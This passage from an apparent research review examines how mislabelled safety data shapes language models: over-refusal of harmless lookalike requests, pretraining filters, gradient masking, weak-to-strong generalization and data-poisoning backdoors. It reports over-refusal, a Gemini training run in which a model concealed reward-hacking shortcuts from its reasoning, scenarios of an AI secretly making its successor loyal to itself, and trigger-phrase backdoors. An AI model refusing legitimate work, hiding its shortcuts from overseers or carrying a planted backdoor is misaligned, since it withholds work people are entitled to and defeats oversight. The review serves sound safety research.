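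The same contrast appeared in models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters, which scored 55–57% with random errors and 49–51% with the false rule. But correct solutions had only a modest advantage over random errors, and on the main dataset they had none in models with fewer than 86 million parameters. One false rule, which changed only the first multiplication in a problem, also left the correct solution with a slight advantage (55.6%), and Krestnikov does not know why. These models are tiny, and the experiment concerns mathematical truth, not safety.

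Still, the result fits the contrast that Egashira and colleagues found in reinforcement learning between random grading errors and rewards for a particular word.

The effect of wrong labels therefore depends most on whether they form a pattern that the model can learn. The financial-advice labeller and a labeller that errs at random both miss 10% of harmful items, but only the financial-advice labeller's mistakes form such a pattern.

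## What happens when benign behaviour is labelled harmful

False alarms tend to form a learnable pattern, because the harmless items that labellers flag mostly resemble harmful ones. The resemblance is often a shared word or phrase that a model can easily pick up.

### How a wrong refusal spreads

Suppose a labeller sees the words "blow up" in "How do I blow up a balloon?" and marks the question harmful, and the developer then pairs it with a standard refusal. Fine-tuning makes the model more likely to open its answer to that question with an apology. The same change to the weights also affects other questions. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, express the effect on the first token of an answer as

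$$\Delta P(\text{refusal} \mid x') \propto K(x', x)$$

where $x$ is the training prompt and $x'$ is any other prompt. The similarity $K$ is high if a weight change that alters the model's output on one prompt also alters it on the other. A question about blowing up an air mattress is probably close enough to the balloon question for refusals to spread, while a question about French verbs is not.

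In preference training, the equivalent mistake is marking a refusal as better than the balloon instructions. DPO then makes the instructions less likely relative to the refusal.

In reinforcement learning, the model can avoid false alarms by refusing, because a grader that looks only for harm has little reason to flag a refusal. Suppose the grader gives 0 to any answer it flags, 1 to a refusal and $1+u$ to a helpful answer that it passes, where $u$ is a bonus for helpfulness. With a false-alarm rate of $b$, helpful answers to harmless requests earn $(1-b)(1+u)$ on average. With a missed-harm rate of $a$, compliance with harmful requests earns $a(1+u)$. The model does best by helping with harmless requests and refusing harmful ones only if

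$$\frac{b}{1-b} < u < \frac{1-a}{a}$$

Some bonus satisfies both conditions whenever $a+b$ is below 1, that is, whenever the net signal is positive. For the HarmBench classifier, with 3% missed harm and 16% false alarms, any bonus between 0.19 and 32 would satisfy them. Without a bonus, even a tiny false-alarm rate makes refusing everything the best strategy.

A bonus that is large enough for the grader's average error rate can still be too small on one topic. If the grader wrongly flags 60% of helpful answers about household chemicals, the bonus has to exceed 1.5 on that topic. With a bonus of 1, the model would learn to refuse those questions while remaining helpful on others.

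### Too many correct refusals

A model can also learn to over-refuse from correct labels, as Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) showed in an early study, *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on 20,000 general instructions with answers, plus 100 to 2,000 harmful instructions with safe responses, most of which were refusals.

Without the safety examples, LLaMA 7B responded unsafely to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness began to fall with only 100 safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000, which made up 2.4% to 4.8% of the training data. This is in line with the 3% the team cites in its summary.

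Bianchi and colleagues measured over-refusal with 50 safe prompts from an early version of *XSTest*, a test suite that Röttger, Kirk and colleagues later published (2024). The prompts sound dangerous but are harmless, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" When the training data included 2,000 safety examples, or 9% of the total, the model responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of the prompts. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few harmless requests of this kind.

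Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment on newer models, with 1,000 refusals and 20,000 general examples. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B responded safely to over 90% of harmful prompts, but they also refused between 6% and 66% of lookalikes, depending on the model and the test set. Refusals of harmful prompts and of lookalikes rose together during training. The similarity $K$ between the two kinds of prompt started high and stayed high, so the training had not taught the model to tell them apart.

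Deliberately wrong labels can also make models refuse ordinary requests, as *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) found. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 to explain why it could not answer various harmless instructions, then used its explanations as training answers. They prepared 5,200 of these false refusals, enough to replace a tenth of a dataset of 52,000. The refusals were as fluent as the original answers by a standard measure, so a filter for odd-looking text would probably miss them.

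Real datasets may well contain both causes. Bianchi and colleagues checked their safe responses by hand, yet one of their training examples is a refusal to list the worst insults, which many people would consider a harmless request. Wrong refusals can also outnumber correct ones, because harmless requests are common. A 5% false-alarm rate on 20,000 harmless requests would produce 1,000 wrong refusals, as many as all the refusals in Lu and colleagues' training data.

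Correcting the labels would remove those 1,000 refusals, but it would not stop the model from generalising correct refusals to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Deleting every flagged item could make this problem worse, because many of the deleted items would be harmless requests of this kind, which could have taught the model when not to refuse.

### Changing the training data

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi et al., 2026) studies how training a model to refuse harmful requests can lead it to refuse harmless ones. One training request asks for the steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office. The model should refuse, but it can also learn to associate refusal with harmless elements of the request, such as opening a cabinet and retrieving documents.

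The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful training requests to remove the harm. In one rewritten request, for example, the user wanted to open a cabinet legally. An uncensored version of Llama 3 refused 3.6% of the rewritten requests before training and all of them after fine-tuning on refusals alone. When the training also included benign data, the model refused 71% of the rewritten requests and 45% of looser versions that dropped details such as the cabinet.

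Xue and colleagues then built 248 benign training examples from the rewritten requests and used them in place of about 22,000 general ones. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, kept the requests the same and changed the wording of the refusals. They fine-tuned models on 1,024 general examples and 256 refusals, which either included a stock sentence such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" or gave only the explanation that followed it. Lu and colleagues added lookalikes from XSTest to their training data.

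The table shows each measure before and after the change. Xue et al. and Lu et al. tested lookalikes from the OR-Bench benchmark, while Kim and Kim used XSTest and counted partial refusals as refusals. The tests for harmful requests also differ, so the rows are not directly comparable.

| Source | Model | Change to the data | Lookalikes refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | Llama 3, uncensored | 248 matched examples instead of 22,000 general ones | 99.9% → 59.2% | 1.4% → 8.0% |
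| same | Qwen2.5, uncensored | same | 99.6% → 51.6% | 0.5% → 4.9% |
| Kim and Kim | Llama-3.1-8B | Stock refusal sentence removed | 61% → 29% | 2% → 6% |
| same | Mistral-7B | same | 51% → 25% | 0% → 6% |
| Lu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Lookalikes added | 66% → 47% | 5% → 5% |
| same | Llama-3-8B | same | 41% → 41% | 7% → 9% |

Most of the improvements also reduced safety by a few percentage points, but refusals usually fell by much more. Kim and Kim found almost no loss of safety on a separate set of jailbreak tests.

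The matched examples probably worked better than the XSTest lookalikes because they came from the requests the model was learning to refuse. The closeness of the match made a large difference. When Xue and colleagues allowed each matched example to lack one detail, refusals of ordinary chat prompts rose from 21% to 55%, while the share of harmful requests answered fell from 8.0% to 3.5%.

Some of Xue and colleagues' improvement may come from an unusually bad starting point. With the general examples, their Llama model refused 96% of school maths problems and 99% of database questions. They suggest that database terms such as "drop" and "inject" sound dangerous, but that cannot explain why the model refused maths problems. The weight Xue and colleagues gave to refusals may be partly responsible, since Bianchi and colleagues' models still answered ordinary instructions after training on similar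 general data. Even with the matched examples, Xue and colleagues' model refused far more than the 17% of lookalikes it had refused before safety training.

Kim and Kim's results suggest that the form of a correct refusal also matters. The stock sentence is much the same for every harmful request, so a model can learn to produce it in response to alarming words, whereas an explanation has to fit the request. When the explanations named the forbidden act, as in "Counterfeiting money is illegal", Llama refused only 20% of lookalikes and answered 5% of harmful requests. Moving the stock sentence from the beginning of the response to the end also cut refusals of lookalikes, from 61% to 40%.

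Lu and colleagues tested the similarity explanation more directly. Before safety training, they trained the model's early and middle layers to represent lookalikes and harmful prompts differently, which lowered $K$ between the two. After the usual safety training, Qwen2.5-7B refused 29% of the OR-Bench lookalikes instead of 66%, and Llama-3-8B refused 15% instead of 41%. Safety fell by one or two points, and the models did slightly worse on some knowledge tests.

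### Can false alarms shift values?

A model that won't explain how to inflate a balloon is unhelpful, but its values may be fine. Still, false alarms could affect more than refusals. The insecure-code experiment suggested that models generalise from what their training examples imply about the assistant, and thousands of needless refusals might imply an assistant that distrusts its users. The over-refusal studies above did not test this, because they measured refusals, safety and general ability but did not include the open-ended questions that reveal emergent misalignment.

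The closest evidence comes from an accident at Google. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty meant for shortcuts, or reward hacking, also applied to the model's written reasoning. Writing openly about a shortcut is useful because it lets people notice the problem, so penalising that honesty was a false alarm. The penalty also gave the model an incentive not to mention its shortcuts, because those it left out were more likely to go unpenalised, which is missed harm.

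Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run that did not contribute to any production model. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

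Despite the 61% figure, the model may still have mentioned most shortcuts, but less often or in fewer words. If the 26% rise applies to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent ones would have risen from 11 to 46, while open ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. The cause of the rise in shortcuts is less clear, because reinforcement learning can encourage them anyway and the quoted passage gives no figure for them in the comparison run. It is also debatable whether the model's values shifted when it became less open about its behaviour, because Google measured this on the training tasks, and a shift in values in the sense used here would have to appear on unrelated prompts.

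In *Further Meditations on the "Sorry Dave-idad, I'm afraid I can't do that" Incident*, simeon_c (2026) conjectures, more ambitiously, that refusal training itself makes a model misaligned near forbidden subjects if it trains the model to resist every attempt at misuse. simeon_c argues that no human mind withstands the persistent, sophisticated manipulation that these models can resist, and that such resistance may require something like paranoia about anything close to those subjects. A model could then act against a legitimate user working on, say, computer security.

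The post's only evidence is one incident in which AI agents in effect told the author's co-founder that they could not do what he wanted. It gives no measurements, and one incident is not enough to tell whether refusal training was the cause.

Xue and colleagues' results give limited support to part of the mechanism. Their models refused harmless requests more often the closer those requests were to the harmful training data, and simeon_c predicts the same pattern for misaligned behaviour. But refusing a request is different from working against the user, and the insecure-code experiment showed that a model can do one without the other.

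simeon_c proposes a useful test: give a model a series of tasks that range from close to computer security to clearly unrelated, and measure misaligned behaviour at each distance. If it rose steeply near the forbidden subject, the conjecture would become much more plausible, though it would take a comparison with a less heavily trained model to show that refusal training was the cause. Another proposed experiment would compare refusals trained into the model with external filters that block its output. simeon_c tentatively suspects that filters could have a similar effect because they can cut off an agent in the middle of its work.

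### Why developers accept false alarms

Developers often tolerate false alarms because they consider missed harm much worse. If one missed harm is $C$ times as bad as one false alarm, refusing is the better choice whenever the probability of harm exceeds $1/(1+C)$. With $C$ = 20, that threshold is about 5%. A strict labeller also lowers a model's cut-off for refusing, so a cautious developer may see little reason to correct the labeller's errors.

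This is sensible for some content, because a person who gets a needless refusal can rephrase the question or look elsewhere, but nobody can take back a weapons recipe. False alarms are also easier to overlook. In Bianchi and colleagues' study, training with 2,000 safety examples hardly changed the model's scores on standard ability tests, even though the model was by then mishandling more than half of the safe XSTest prompts. A single harmful answer is also probably more likely to embarrass a company in public than a thousand unnecessary refusals.

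The balance also depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose 1% of 10,000 requests are harmful, and Xue and colleagues' results for Llama hold for all of them. Training with general examples instead of matched ones would prevent about 7 harmful answers but cause nearly 3,600 extra refusals of ordinary chat requests. That would be worthwhile only if a harmful answer were at least 540 times as bad as a needless refusal. Instructions for a biological weapon are clearly that bad and a list of insults clearly isn't, so a single level of strictness for all subjects is hard to justify.

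Some needless refusals also reduce safety. simeon_c argues that restrictions on computer security work mostly hold back companies trying to defend themselves, since sophisticated attackers get around them anyway. simeon_c therefore recommends removing most cybersecurity safeguards but keeping external filters for biological risks. The proposal would, simeon_c concedes, give low-skilled attackers more help, and the post doesn't estimate whether defenders would gain more.

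## Mistakes in filtering pretraining data

Developers of pretraining filters tend to accept many false alarms, because a false alarm during pretraining only removes a document and does not teach the model to refuse.

### What a biology filter removed

Recall is the share of harmful documents that a filter catches, or 1 minus the missed-harm rate. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are harmful. When O'Brien and colleagues tested their blocklist of 6,178 biology terms on about 30,000 documents, it had 98% recall but only 44% precision.

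Over a third of those test documents were harmful, so precision is probably lower on ordinary web text. The blocklist alone removed 8.42% of the pretraining data, or about 35 million documents. When a classifier rechecked the flagged documents and removed only those it rated at least 50% likely to be harmful, the share removed fell to 0.94%. If the classifier was right, only about one in nine of the blocklist's removals was justified.

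O'Brien and colleagues set the classifier's cut-off much lower, at about 1%, for most of their two-stage filtering. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, this amounts to treating a missed document as about 94 times as bad as a wrongly removed one.

They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered data and tested them on questions about biology relevant to weapons. In the multiple-choice version, the model sees all four answers. In the other version, it rates each answer without seeing the rest, which makes it harder to use shortcuts. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

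| Filter | Weapons-related biology, multiple choice | Weapons-related biology, answers rated separately | General ability (average of four tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist alone | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, then classifier at 1% | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Filtering removed much of the dangerous knowledge from the models, and mistakenly removing harmless documents did little measurable harm to their general ability. The filtered models also resisted learning the dangerous material through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant papers, but they could still use dangerous information when the prompt contained it.

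### Why the first few errors matter most

Unlike in preference training, no correct labels outvote a pretraining filter's mistakes, and the model learns directly from every harmful passage that gets through.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured how labeling errors affect a filter meant to keep medical knowledge out of small models. The filter removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. They added errors by flipping its labels at random, then trained models with up to 521 million parameters on the filtered data. Small increases in error weakened the filter considerably at first, but further increases made little difference once the error rate was high.

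This pattern makes sense if what a model learns depends on the proportional increase in relevant text. If the share of medical text that the filter misses rises from 1% to 2%, the model sees twice as much of it, but a rise from 40% to 41% adds only 2.5%. This kind of filtering shows no sign of a range in which errors are harmless.

Rathi and Radford found that a poor classifier could still make a good filter if they lowered its cut-off until it caught nearly all the text it was meant to remove. The model then has to learn its other skills from less text, and the most aggressive filters made it worse at everything. That loss may matter more as developers run short of data. Mohri and Duchi (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that with enough compute, it was best not to filter text for quality at all.

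### Setting parameters aside for harmful text

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) proposes training on the harmful text but confining what the model learns from it to a part that developers can delete. The method, Selective Gradient Masking, reserves a few attention heads and hidden units in every layer for the harmful material. In one experiment, it reserved 1 of 32 heads and 64 of 2,048 units.

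The method divides the training text into three groups and treats the gradient, which is used to calculate the change to each parameter, differently for each group.

| Training text | Part of the model that makes the prediction | Parameters that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled harmful | All of it | Only the reserved ones |
| Confidently labelled harmless | All except the reserved part | Only the others |
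| Unlabelled | All of it | All |

For harmful text, the method calculates the gradient as usual but sets it to zero outside the reserved part. For text confidently labeled harmless, it switches off the reserved part, so the rest of the model learns to work without it. When training ends, the developer sets all the reserved parameters to zero.

Harmful text that the labeller missed falls into the unlabelled group and can change any parameter. Even so, the reserved part absorbs much of what the model learns from it. A simplified calculation shows one reason. Suppose that fully learning the harmful material takes one unit of knowledge, with an amount $u$ in the reserved part and $r$ in the rest. Training pushes in proportion to what is still missing, $1-u-r$. All the harmful text pushes $u$ up, but only the undetected share, $s$, pushes $r$ up. Learning stops when $u+r=1$, which leaves

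$$r = \frac{s}{1+s}$$

in the part that survives deletion. If 20% of the harmful text is undetected, $r$ is 17%. With plain filtering there is no reserved part to supply the missing knowledge, so the same undetected text would keep pushing $r$ up until it reached 1.

In a real network, undetected text also changes the reserved part more strongly. Shilov and colleagues trained a model on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish standing in for harmful text, and then measured the gradients from new stories without masking. Relative to parameter size, Spanish stories produced much larger gradients in the reserved part than English ones did. An undetected Spanish story therefore tends to improve the part that already handles Spanish, which makes later Spanish stories more likely to do the same. In the other parameters, the two languages produced gradients of similar size, so size cannot be the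 whole explanation, and Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the gradients also matters.

### How well the method tolerates missed text

In their main bilingual test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on 1.2 billion tokens and hid a growing share of the Spanish text from the labeller. With plain filtering, the model's Spanish improved rapidly once even a little Spanish text got through. With masking it improved more slowly, and the masked model knew less Spanish than the filtered one at every error rate above zero. When 1% of the Spanish text went undetected, masking removed Spanish almost as well as a perfect filter. Masking also left the model with weaker English, roughly equal to that of the filtered model stopped 80% of the way through training.

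The team measured what escaped the reserved part by estimating how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to learn the same amount. When 20% of the Spanish was undetected, the masked model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but learned only as much as an ordinary model would from 965,000. The ratio, which they call leakage, was 0.7%. Plain filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition. Because a model learns the most from the first tokens, more than 0.7% of the knowledge can survive at a leakage of 0.7%.

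Leakage fell steadily as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though all of these models are tiny by current standards. In the largest model, leakage was at most 2% even when 40% of the Spanish text went undetected.

Shilov and colleagues also varied the rate of false alarms. Masking removed more Spanish than filtering at nearly every combination of error rates, except when the labeller caught all the Spanish. Its advantage was especially large when the labeller caught 40% to 80% of the Spanish. But in most combinations, the masked model was worse at English.

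A second test used a real classifier's mistakes. The team trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. They labelled each article with the topic that Wikipedia's classifier rated most likely, so an article labelled "medicine" could still contain a lot of biology. They compared masking with a filter that removed only articles labelled biology and a stricter one that also removed those labelled medicine, chemistry, or earth and environment.

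The table shows how much less compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same performance. A high figure means the model learned little about the topic.

| Topic | Masking | Biology filter | Stricter filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Related sciences | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General knowledge | 5% | −10% | −15% |

Masking removed the most biology while keeping more of the related sciences than the stricter filter did. It reduced general knowledge by as much as wasting 5% of the training compute would, or 6% by another figure in the same paper. The filters improved general knowledge on this measure because the compute they saved went to training on more general articles.

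The masked model needed 92 million tokens of fine-tuning to relearn biology, as many as the model trained on data from the stricter filter. A model whose biology knowledge had been suppressed after training needed only 13 million.

These experiments measure how well a model predicts text, which is only a rough guide to what it can do. Biology also made up about 4% of the Wikipedia data, probably far more than the share of weapons material in web text. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) later applied a related method to larger models, with up to 32 billion parameters, and tested a harder kind of error by using monitors with systematic blind spots.

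### Knowledge is not values

All of this concerns what a model knows. A model that knows nothing about pathogens can still deceive its users.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise facts, which come from few documents, but not on general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests. They tested another team's models, which were trained on data filtered for harmful content in general, and found that they were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than models trained on unfiltered data.

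Filtering can remove examples that a model needs to recognise bad behaviour. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), removing the most toxic 9% of a dataset cut a model's toxic output by about 18% but made the model about 1% worse at identifying toxic text.

This problem seems to be smaller for factual knowledge. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions. A model with medical tokens removed from its pretraining data refused these questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of other questions. They suggest that the filtered model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxic text mostly uses familiar words, so recognising it takes more understanding. But when they filtered out whole documents instead of tokens, the model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

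In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether toxic text could make later alignment easier. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. Before any alignment, a model with 10% 4chan text scored 49.5 out of 100 for toxicity on one test, compared with 41.4 for a model trained only on clean text. After alignment training, the model with 4chan text scored lower than the clean-text model.

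| 4chan share of pretraining text | Toxicity after supervised fine-tuning | Toxicity after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 38.9 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 33.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 27.5 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 26.9 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 29.3 |

The benefit was large for DPO and small for supervised fine-tuning. Li and colleagues also tested steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from toxicity during generation. Weak steering cut toxicity to 16.3 in the model pretrained on data with 10% 4chan text, but only to 36.3 in the model pretrained on clean data.

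Their explanation is that a model trained on few toxic examples represents toxicity with the same internal directions as unrelated concepts, so suppressing toxicity also disrupts other abilities. More examples give toxicity a more distinct representation. As evidence, they found that simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity identified toxic text slightly better when the models had been trained on 4chan data.

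A toxicity filter can therefore miss a modest number of documents, perhaps without lasting harm, as long as competent alignment training follows. However, these models were small, and rude language is only a narrow part of what "values" covers.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports a compatible result for models with 1.7 billion parameters. A model that saw only safe text throughout pretraining was the most likely to complete harmful requests under ordinary sampling. The safest models saw safe text for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining, then a mixture that included harmful material rewritten to explain the danger and examples of refusals. Versions of this schedule also did better after instruction tuning and after further training on harmless maths problems. Because the mixture included refusals, the experiment cannot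 show that exposure to harmful content caused the improvement.

### Stories about AI

Text about how AI systems behave relates more directly to a model's values. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models whose training data differed mainly in such text. One model used ordinary web data. Another used data filtered with a blocklist, which removed most discussion of AI, along with hostile fictional machines such as HAL 9000. The other two used ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

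The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the AI itself. The scenarios were divided into two sets, and the synthetic documents covered situations from only the first. The table shows the share of misaligned choices before any alignment training.

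| Pretraining text | Scenarios covered by the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had a much larger effect than adding bad ones or removing AI text altogether. Tice and colleagues got about the same result when they combined the good examples with filtering as when they used the good examples alone. A filter's false alarms could therefore matter more than its misses if it discards stories in which an AI behaves well. This is an inference, because the team did not vary the filter's error rates. Real web text may also have few stories as pointed as the synthetic ones.

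Much of the effect survived supervised fine-tuning and DPO. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary data still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with good examples. Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of pretraining worked nearly as well as including them throughout. After alignment training, the model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time with the late addition and 13.2% with the examples included throughout.

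The bad examples had a less predictable effect. After the same alignment training, the model that had seen them throughout pretraining was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary data. This resembles Li and colleagues' result for toxicity, and Tice and colleagues offer a similar explanation. But some models given the bad examples late in pretraining remained more misaligned after alignment training, so whether missed documents cause lasting damage may depend on when the model sees them.

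Choosing between two written options is a weak test of values, and the researchers could afford only one training run per model. They also did not test reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily.

Pretraining text might also affect how far a later labelling mistake spreads. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the share of misaligned examples in the pretraining of models on an artificial dataset, then fine-tuned them on narrow bad behaviour. On the hardest task, increasing that share from about a third to 100% raised the rate of misalignment outside the fine-tuned area from 7% to 15%. On the easiest task, it made little difference. Good examples in pretraining may not limit this spread. Tice and colleagues tested whether their stories of well-behaved AI reduced emergent misalignment and found no benefit.

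## Does tolerance grow or shrink with model size?

Many of the experiments described so far used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the models most people use are probably much larger. Larger models might cope better with wrong labels because they know more before fine-tuning begins, so they could treat scattered mistakes as noise and follow the correct majority. But they might also cope worse, because they tend to learn from fewer examples and could pick up a pattern from just a few mistakes that follow it.

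### Students that outperform their teachers

The best-known evidence that large models can overcome label errors is weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels becomes more accurate than the weaker model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied it at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. They fine-tuned a small model, the teacher, on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. To find out how well the larger model could have done, they also fine-tuned a copy of it on correct labels and called that result the ceiling.

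Their measure, performance gap recovered (PGR), combines the three accuracies:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 50%. A student no better than its teacher has a PGR of 0%.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used roughly ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The effect of size depended on the task.

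| Task | PGR | With a larger student and the same teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks (median) | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the smallest teachers, up to 40% or more when teacher and student are close in size | Falls |
| Preferences between ChatGPT answers | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Roughly constant |

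Of the three tasks, the preference task is the closest to safety training, and students gained least on it. Performance gap recovered (PGR) can fall without accuracy falling, because a larger student also has a higher ceiling. On chess puzzles, though, accuracy levelled off as students grew and may have declined.

On the language tasks, larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller students, although they had more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller models, at least when fine-tuning data is limited. Longer training weakened this protection. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy on the preference task often rose and then fell before it finished one pass through the data.

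*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found similar overfitting in three series of models on maths problems and attributes it to strong models' ability to fit wrong labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) likewise concludes from theory and experiments that a strong student should not be trained too much on weak labels.

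### Which mistakes students copy

Burns and colleagues also compared different kinds of mistake at the same label accuracy. They trained simple classifiers on one model's internal representation of science questions, using the labels from one classifier (the teacher) to train another (the student). The teacher could use only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce all of the teacher's mistakes, and it ended up barely more accurate than the teacher. When the student was instead trained on correct labels with enough flipped at random to match the teacher's accuracy, it became much more accurate than its labels.

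A third version added random flips to a teacher's labels. The student filtered out most of the flips but kept the teacher's own mistakes, so it finished at about the teacher's original accuracy.

A model copies its teacher's errors most easily when the prompt contains the teacher's answer. Burns and colleagues added a sentence to each question that stated the teacher's answer and asked whether the model agreed. Average performance gap recovered (PGR) on the language tasks dropped from about 20% to 0.2%. They worry that future models will be very good at predicting what human labellers would say, which would make human errors easier to copy than a small model's errors are today.

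Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact formula for a simple kind of student, one that reproduces whatever part of its labels it can represent and ignores the rest. Let $f$ be the correct answers and $e$ the teacher's error, and split each into a part that the student can represent ("in") and a part that it cannot ("out"). With unlimited data, the average squared errors are

$$\text{teacher} = \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2 + \|e_{\text{out}}\|^2 \qquad \text{student} = \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2 + \|f_{\text{out}}\|^2$$

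The student is more accurate than the teacher if the teacher's errors that it cannot copy outweigh the part of the truth that it cannot learn. In one example, two groups of teachers have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other.

Li and Cai keep the student fixed, but their formula suggests that a larger student could do better or worse, because it can represent more of the truth and more of the teacher's error. Suppose a small student misses 2 units of truth and copies 1 unit of error, for a total error of 3. A larger student that misses no truth does better if it copies 2 units of error and worse if it copies 4. A student able to represent everything would copy the teacher exactly. Real fine-tuning is short and draws on what the model already knows, which may be why Burns's largest students copied less.

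Two other theoretical papers also distinguish random from systematic error. In *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), the student filters out much of the random variation in its teacher's labels, but the teacher's structural gaps limit what the student can learn. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) studies how fast error falls as data grows, and gives a more optimistic result for systematic error. A well-chosen student can always improve on a poorly tuned teacher's rate if random variation causes most of the teacher's error, and in some settings it can do so even if systematic bias causes most of it.

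### Recent results on preferences and safety

Larger students also recovered more of the performance gap in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), which used GPT-2 as the teacher. With ordinary fine-tuning, a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters recovered 11.0% of the gap, and one with 7 billion recovered 29.5%. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters recovered 3.3%, and one with 8 billion recovered 16.7%, though the two Llama models come from different releases.

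*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports that larger students gain more from weak preference signals. In one comparison, a 7-billion-parameter student with a 3-billion-parameter teacher improved more than a 3-billion-parameter student with a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher. The larger student also had a larger teacher, so student size may not explain the difference. As in chess, gains were smaller when the teacher was much smaller than the student.

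Weak labels can lower reward models' scores only slightly on average. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tested reward models on preferences from a different source than their training data. Models trained on a weak teacher's labels scored 1.15 points lower than the same models trained on correct labels.

The evidence on safety-related properties is mixed. In *Generalizing Trust* (2025), students trained in the ordinary way were no fairer than their teachers. Students surpassed their teachers in fairness and robustness when the training of both explicitly rewarded those properties, but comparable training for privacy produced no improvement over the teachers.

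Success with small models also may not carry over to large ones. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on chat preferences labelled by a 0.5-billion-parameter model. Two researchers spent a week tuning existing methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 23%. A team of AI agents then found a method that reached 97%, although the agents could submit unlimited attempts for scoring, which may have inflated the result. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method also reached 94% in maths and 47% in coding.

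Another of the agents' methods had reached 78% with the small models. Wen and colleagues then tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, where it improved the result by half a point, which could easily be chance. They suspect they failed to draw out the larger model's own judgments well enough to correct the labels.

### A fixed number of planted documents

The evidence for the opposite expectation comes mostly from deliberate data poisoning. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* tests whether larger models need more poisoned documents to learn one. The researchers pretrained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models were trained on the standard amount of text, about 20 tokens per parameter. The training text included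 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase came before gibberish.

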